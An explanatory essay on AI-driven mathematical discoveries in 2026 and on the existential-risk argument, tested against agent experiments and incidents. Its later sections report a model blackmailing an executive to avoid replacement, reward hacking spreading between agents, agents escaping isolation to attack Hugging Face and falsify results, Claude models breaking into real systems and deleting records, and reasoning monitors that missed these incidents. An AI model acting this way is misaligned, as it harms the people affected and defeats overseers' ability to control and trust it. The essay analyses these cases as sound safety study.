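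AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, can rewrite whole programs. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues describe how it works in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The model repeatedly "mutates" some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores return to the database. The software also keeps some variety among them, since the best program so far may not lead to better ones.

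The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, so the system's main advantage was working on so many areas at once.

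People did much of the work in these discoveries, including writing good evaluators to score the programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If a user leaves a requirement out of the score, the search will favour programs that violate it whenever doing so raises the score.

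### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Away from the edges, each point in this grid also has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four lie along the horizontal and vertical lines, and the other eight are at that distance because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. Other grid distances give even more pairs, but Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give many more than such grids. He conjectured a maximum of *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

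In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model, a general-purpose reasoning LLM, disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) had given it a collection of Erdős's problems. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This advantage appears only for enormous numbers of points, since *n*^0.014 does not reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹. The conjecture is still false, because it was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

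The proof starts from the familiar grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries and so allow more differences of length 1. It used results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these results well but had not expected them to matter for distances on a plane.

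The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model, that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, and that the paper has no human authors. Outside mathematicians also checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

The experts disagreed somewhat about how original the result was. Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model used old tools in a new way. Several experts said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been richer, since it would probably have needed new insights.

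Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of Erdős's problems, asked in the companion paper whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". Later work supports him. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

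### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and uses addition and multiplication to turn it into another list. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible within any small enough region. The Jacobian conjecture stated that such a map must also be reversible as a whole.

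In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his casual post on X. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) record in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. They confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle, and others published a check in Lean, another proof checker, on the day of the announcement.

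A reader can check part of the counterexample by hand. Terence Tao sets out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For example, the third number in the output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which at the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A longer calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

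Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this complexity, well over a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel, and each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find one.

He then explained why such a map can exist. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But someone who starts with one pair and changes the cubic slightly can follow each root and work out the new pair. This fails only if the linear factor shares a root with the quadratic. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, which is the combination the conjecture ruled out.

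The rest of the argument restricts this multiplication to a set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify by calculation that one such set works, but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation. He discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations, so people and models worked together on explaining the result as well as finding it.

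### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the spread of prime numbers among the whole numbers to the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which the function equals zero. His conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is that all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line. If they do, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 130 too many.

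Models first made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt to prove it with an unreleased version of Claude. The attempt failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. By October, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) pointed out that human experts had worked through that proof, unlike several other recent AI proofs.

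On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis and a generalisation. He writes that he directed the work towards a setting similar to a simpler one in which two quite different ideas had worked together, and that Claude then supplied many of the steps that surprised him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took months under expert guidance, whereas the unit distance proof came from a model that OpenAI had not aimed specifically at that problem.

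Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked the code within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement, which experts had vetted earlier, matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. They also ran the proof through several independent checking programs in case Lean itself had a fault. Two of these programs have been mathematically proven to be unable to accept a false proof.

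Explaining the proof is taking longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the machine checks on all 175,187 files and began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. In his 265-page draft of 22 November, he reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly. Mathematicians so far have only a partial account of why the hypothesis is true.

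On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of an attempted proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Models can therefore help check proofs as well as generate them, even when nobody has translated the proof into code.

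### A four-dimensional sphere that isn't smooth in the usual way

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if a continuous, reversible map connects them. A stricter standard requires the map to be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with *y* = *x*³, which is smooth, although its inverse, the cube root, becomes vertical at zero. Michael Freedman settled the continuous version of the conjecture in 1982, but whether some space could match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly remained open until OpenAI's model constructed such spaces.

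The release contained six papers and a Lean proof that at least one such "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The Lean proof uses a different argument from the lead paper and does not cover further claims in the papers, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

That paper uses tools called lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the proof followed a programme she had helped develop, but joked that without a Lean version it might be "nonsense". She set up a public project to write the Lean version and invited people to have their own AI systems work on it. Specialists had only begun to examine the papers.

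A Lean check is very strong evidence for the formal statement, but it may provide no evidence about a written argument published with it. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who compared the Lean and written proofs of an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that they did not correspond.

### Successes and attempts

These cases are part of a much larger trend. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

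Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This wider count doesn't support the idea that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though three of the four results above refute a conjecture.

Counting mentions of a problem measures its fame, not how much mathematicians learn from its solution. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) likewise concludes that AI has probably sped up mathematics but that the value of the extra work is hard to measure. A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Quanta Magazine reports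 that 111 problems on his list changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of those had also been solved years earlier.

Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and a search engine may miss the paper if it describes the problem in different words. But finding it is evidence of a good literature search, not of a new proof. Anyone judging a claimed discovery has to check that it is both new and correct.

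Developers also publish their successes more readily than their failures. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released ten results that it said had cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures tried, and also cited a set of 50 unsolved problems, of which AI systems had solved 3. Epoch AI built this set partly to separate problems by importance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Newer models have probably surpassed both figures.

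Another project, First Proof, set the problems in advance. In its first round, mathematicians posed small unpublished results from their own research and encrypted the answers until a fixed date, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. In a later round, 30 mathematicians graded the attempts by hand. Carolyn Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that four AI systems together earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems. This is a better guide to reliability than a list of successes, but ten problems give only a rough estimate, and no single system necessarily solved all seven.

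Large numbers of papers are hard to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* that it withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. Those 17 are only 2.4% of the papers, but they reflect what readers noticed in one day, and few people are qualified to judge any one of the papers.

### Where checking is slow or vague

Results are weaker in research that lacks a proof checker like Lean. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of invention.

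Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can run every experiment competently and still not produce research that experts accept.

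The number of candidates that can be tested helps explain the difference. A program can score thousands of cap sets in the time it takes to train one network. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and a laboratory can run 20 experiments, it has about a 2% chance of testing a right one. Training results also vary by chance, so some bad ideas will look good. For questions such as whether a paper is worth publishing, nobody can write down a test.

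Language models could still eventually make discoveries in AI research. Parts of the field have quick, clear scores, and faster progress in those parts is one reason people worry about existential risk. But success in mathematics is weak evidence that models will succeed in subjects where a wrong idea takes months to detect.

### Is hallucination useful variation?

Some researchers value hallucination because they think a model that never departed from known facts could not propose anything new. They are partly right, because a search needs variety, and always choosing the most probable token tends to produce the same candidate from the same prompt.

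But useful candidates are far from random. Almost no randomly chosen polynomial map has a constant Jacobian determinant, so variety alone would not have led to Alpöge's counterexample. Not every wrong candidate is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, either. A program that AlphaEvolve tests and rejects does not mislead anyone, but an invented citation in a legal brief is presented to the reader as fact.

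Charles Rathkopf examines how scientists cope with hallucinations in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025). One of his cases is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is not a language model. It can produce a convincing structure for part of a protein that has no fixed shape. Rathkopf argues that this risk is limited and manageable because what scientists already know about proteins shapes AlphaFold's training, and because its confidence scores let users screen out doubtful regions. He restricts the argument to fields with mature theories.

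His account supports the discovery-engine view but not the praise of hallucination. AlphaFold is useful despite its hallucinations, because scientists can find and discard them. Chatbots' errors are harder to screen out because their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, as the negative scores on SimpleQA showed.

In Epoch AI's test, the models overstated their results in their write-ups. Such errors can do more harm than a bad idea, which wastes one experiment, because a false report of success can lead people to keep and build on an idea that failed.

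### Variation without selection

A related objection is that a generator is only one part of a system that makes discoveries. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought, like evolution, needs a source of variation, a way to select among the variants and a way to preserve the ones selected. On this view, a model trained to produce likely text supplies only the variation, and people are wrong to credit it with discoveries that also depend on selection and preservation.

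In FunSearch, an evaluator selected among the model's functions and a database preserved the selected ones; without them, the model would have produced mostly useless functions. Reasoning models depend less on external selection. Their training already includes selection, because it makes the token sequences that led to correct answers more probable, and they can try an approach and abandon it while working on a problem. OpenAI says that the model it used on the unit distance problem had no surrounding software to search through proof strategies, so the model must have done much of this selection itself.

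Discoveries made with language models are still preserved mostly outside the models. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, what mathematicians had believed about the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. A human discoverer would have remembered it. A released model's weights do not change when one copy discovers something, so the result survived because people published and checked it.

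### What people contribute

Mathematicians still chose most of these problems, guided some of the work, and decided which results mattered. Scientists already disagreed before 2026 about whether that should continue. For their 2025 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues invited four groups of scientists to debate the question.

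Schulz and colleagues argued that working with an LLM is not fundamentally different from working with human collaborators, who also make mistakes. Bender and colleagues replied that LLMs are overhyped and often misused, and that scientists should prefer specialised tools that are easier to interpret. Marelli and colleagues focused mainly on responsible use and on making clear what a model had contributed. Botvinick and Gershman wanted people to remain responsible for setting the direction of science.

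The discoveries of 2026 weaken part of the case for specialised tools, since a general-purpose model solved the unit distance problem. They also strengthen the case for interpretability, because a proof that no one can follow gives mathematicians much less to use elsewhere. Alpöge's account fits the comparison of a model to a collaborator better than any earlier example did. Still, a human colleague who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could have spent the next month explaining the proof and answering for any gaps. Claude can help write an explanation, but Alpöge is the one who has promised to understand the argument and present it properly.

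Botvinick and Gershman's position is harder to test, because it is about what people ought to decide. OpenAI similarly writes that people "choose the problems that matter". People did choose Erdős's question, which had been open since 1946. This may become less true as models get better at proposing questions, but that skill does not settle who should choose among them.

### Copying and understanding

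The main results of 2026 were not copies of known solutions. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for a model to memorise, and Claude's reply to Cook suggests that its training data described that conjecture as open. First Proof also ruled out copying, by encrypting its answers. It is harder to rule out that a model drew on unpublished work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours circulated about where the Navier–Stokes proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

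The models did reuse existing methods, in that the unit distance proof combined established theorems and the lead paper on exotic spheres followed an existing programme. Human mathematicians usually work this way too, so reusing methods does not distinguish the models from people. It is consistent with the view that models recombine what others have written, provided "recombine" includes finding a connection that specialists had missed for 80 years. Used that broadly, the word no longer implies that the output is unoriginal or unreliable.

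Scott Aaronson titled his post on the Riemann proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The joke applies to anyone who expected such models to fail at hard mathematics, but Bender denies having predicted this. Form also matters more in mathematics than in any other subject. Lean checks a proof by applying rules to symbols, without reference to anything outside them, so a system could in principle produce valid proofs without knowing what a word like "coconut" refers to.

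However, the rules do not specify which proof to look for. There are far too many valid steps to try them all, so the model had to find the few that led to a proof. A mathematician would do this by understanding how the ideas fit together. To find out whether the model has a similar understanding, researchers would have to trace the calculation behind such a step, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the sum of 36 and 59.

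## The case for existential risk and the evidence from agents

An agent's actions take effect at once, so a check can come too late, whereas a wrong proof does no harm before someone checks it. People who worry about existential risk fear that one day nobody will be able to undo what an agent has done. Their argument is about future systems, but the evidence comes from experiments and accidents with present ones, and it supports some steps of the argument much better than others.

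### The argument in four claims

The argument combines four claims:

- AI systems will become better than people at the tasks that decide who has power, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking.
- Training does not reliably give such systems the aims that their developers intended.
- The systems will have the means to act on their aims, through computers, money or people.
- People will not be able to correct them in time.

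An unintended aim can be dangerous without being hostile. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes instrumental convergence, the idea that a system can pursue almost any objective better if it has more power and resources. For example, a system that aimed only to prove theorems would still have a use for every computer it could reach and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

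The conclusion needs all four claims to be true, so modest disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 41% (0.8⁴). At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 20% each it is less than 0.2%. For the same reason, evidence for a single claim has a limited effect. Someone who started at 50% for each claim and then became certain that training produces unintended aims would move from about 6% to 12.5%.

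Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the strong form of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their case for unintended aims relies partly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI system could likewise end up pursuing something that accompanied success in training, and new options could let it do so without achieving what it was trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers will get only one try. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but will then have to rely on those methods for the first system that is strong enough.

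The analogy explains how training could fail, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. Unlike evolution, developers can test a model and change its training, at least while the model is too weak to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is far above the 5% median that AI Impacts found among researchers, and it is justified only if all four claims are almost certain.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities this would take but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes the tests less informative. The report came out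 about five months before the most serious incidents of 2026.

### Competence rather than understanding

The four claims require competent goal-directed behaviour, which means choosing actions that bring about some outcome and choosing different ones when something blocks the way. They don't require understanding in Bender and Koller's sense of getting from an expression to what a speaker meant by it. Researchers can test for such behaviour by adding obstacles, without settling what the system's words mean. A chess program passes this test within its game because it finds another attack when an opponent blocks the first, even though it doesn't understand what a king is.

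The argument is therefore compatible with either view of understanding. Even a system that understood its developers perfectly might not do what they wanted. Someone who doubts that language models understand could still deny the first claim by arguing that recombining text will never produce superhuman planning or research. The mathematical results of 2026 make that position harder to defend, at least for research.

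The strong form of the argument requires the system to have an aim that persists from one task to the next, which a chess program lacks, because a plan to gain lasting power takes longer than one task. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have such aims, and most experiments cannot distinguish a lasting aim from a response to current instructions.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

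Summerfield and his colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research like this to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as an invented phrase. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. Trainers had been cueing the right signs without realising it, and one 16-sign "sentence" of Nim's was just repeated begging for an orange.

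Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing. Many studies also lack a control condition. A model told to achieve its goal at all costs, and also to shut itself down, has two conflicting instructions. Wavering between them is poor evidence that the model threatens humanity, because it might also waver over a harmless choice, such as between two desserts, if its instructions were similarly mixed.

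They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", because a model can play many parts and has no single character behind them. They compare it to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is weak evidence of how he behaves at home. In the blackmail study, the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, according to the study's supplementary materials. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

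But the comparison with an actor fails when the actions have real effects. An agent connected to a real email account sends a real threat, even if it is playing a part. The important question for the recipient is how often ordinary circumstances will trigger this behaviour. This argument does not establish the stronger claim that models secretly hold lasting goals of their own, which needs the better evidence that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They think such goals are possible in principle, since training rewards can be badly specified and the training data contain many examples of human scheming.

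### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoids several of these faults. Its 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents compared agents whose situations differed in one respect. The study concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test, but an agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

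When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The share of agents that copied the same cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated too.

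Vaid compares this to people following the norms of a group, but also offers a simpler explanation. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, and a teammate's cheat showed the agents code that did. Both explanations probably have some truth. The label made a large difference, which fits the idea that acceptance works as permission, but many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. Agents also cheated without a teammate. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, against 4 of 68 without that sentence.

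Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

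Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often one would arise in normal work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a cheat on its own. The agents were working on mathematical problems and shared a library of accepted proofs. One discovered how to satisfy the automatic checker without proving anything. The platform then added the fraudulent proofs to the library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

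These results modestly support the claim that training does not reliably produce the intended aims. Developers wanted agents that follow instructions, but the agents often break them when a check seems to allow it. The results also suggest that testing one agent at a time can miss behaviour that appears in groups.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether models can break into software through a specified flaw. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened next, on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. Although each agent was meant to work in isolation, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around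 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to some of its private databases.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would check how they got each answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks immediately. The attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about the scorer, including ways to trick it.

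Many of the agents judged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which it considered social engineering. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

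Of the agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. This does not mean that 90% of agents in general would join an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents were also a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

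The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as mere persistence at a task. They shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. Nobody had asked the agents to help one another, and some of them noted this in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

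The investigation had serious limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI and could answer only seven agreed questions, mostly about a single week. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The team could not run the main model themselves, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. There was too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack.

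### Claude models that left their tests

Anthropic's incidents were smaller, but the company could rerun the models and change the evidence they saw, so we can learn more about why they acted as they did. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each case involved a single agent or separate runs of the same test, with no coordination.

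In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a real company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in July, it took such statements largely at face value and described the cases as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that interpretation. Researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of the model were shown the same results without the preceding transcript,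 they were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

In another case, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It stopped attacking as soon as it recognised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. In a further case, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. It attacked much less often in reruns with hints that the attack was unauthorised.

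### False belief, recklessness and deception

Reports of these incidents often do not distinguish between false belief, recklessness and deception. A false belief here means only wrong information that guides what the system does. It is the likely cause if correcting the information changes the behaviour. A reckless system carries on even when the signs of harm are clear. Deception requires an attempt to make someone else accept something false.

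| Case | False belief | Recklessness | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents | That the scorer would check how they got an answer | Many continued after noting that the attack was outside their task | Some altered records to fool the scorer; they rarely aimed to fool people |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Said that the internet was simulated, against strong evidence | Clearer signs of reality changed little | No concealment found, but weak signs that its statements did not match its internal state |
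| Internal Claude model | That it was in a replica of the internet | Stopped in the real case but continued in most reruns | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That a real company was part of the exercise | Did not check whether it had permission | None found |

Some of the OpenAI agents wrote about evading automatic security checks. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) gives a representative example of the worst attempts to deceive people, in which an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified results. The ones the investigators saw were small and obvious tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

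It matters whether a model causes harm through a false belief, recklessness or deception, because the remedies differ. Isolating tests from the internet prevents harm when a model is mistaken about whether the internet is real, but a reckless model needs better training to be safe elsewhere. Deception is the worst of the three because it undermines the monitoring that people would use to discover the other two.

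Biased reasoning can have a similar effect without any attempt to deceive. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved. Another monitor, designed to block harmful actions as they happened, reliably caught this behaviour.

### Faster research at the companies themselves

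Future systems are central to the argument, so the speed of progress matters. If AI speeds up AI research, people will have less time to fix the problems these incidents reveal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

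The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Models also improve most easily on well-defined tasks.

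Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows why compounding matters. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles again after each "old year" of progress, meaning the amount that used to take a year. The first old year of progress takes six months, the second three months, and the third about six weeks. However many more are added, the total never exceeds 12 months. Now suppose instead that the speed rises in equal steps, from twice the old pace to three times, then four, then five. One calendar year then brings fewer than three old years of progress, even though an estimate of today's speed would be the same in both cases.

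Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that such rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone, although he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR's finding is relevant to the timing of his forecast, but not to whether the resulting systems would have dangerous aims. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

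### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They reject the view of AI as a new species that people must either control or surrender to. They distinguish between developing a model's abilities, turning them into useful products and getting those products widely adopted. Each step takes time, particularly where errors are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. In a later guide to the essay, they stress that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

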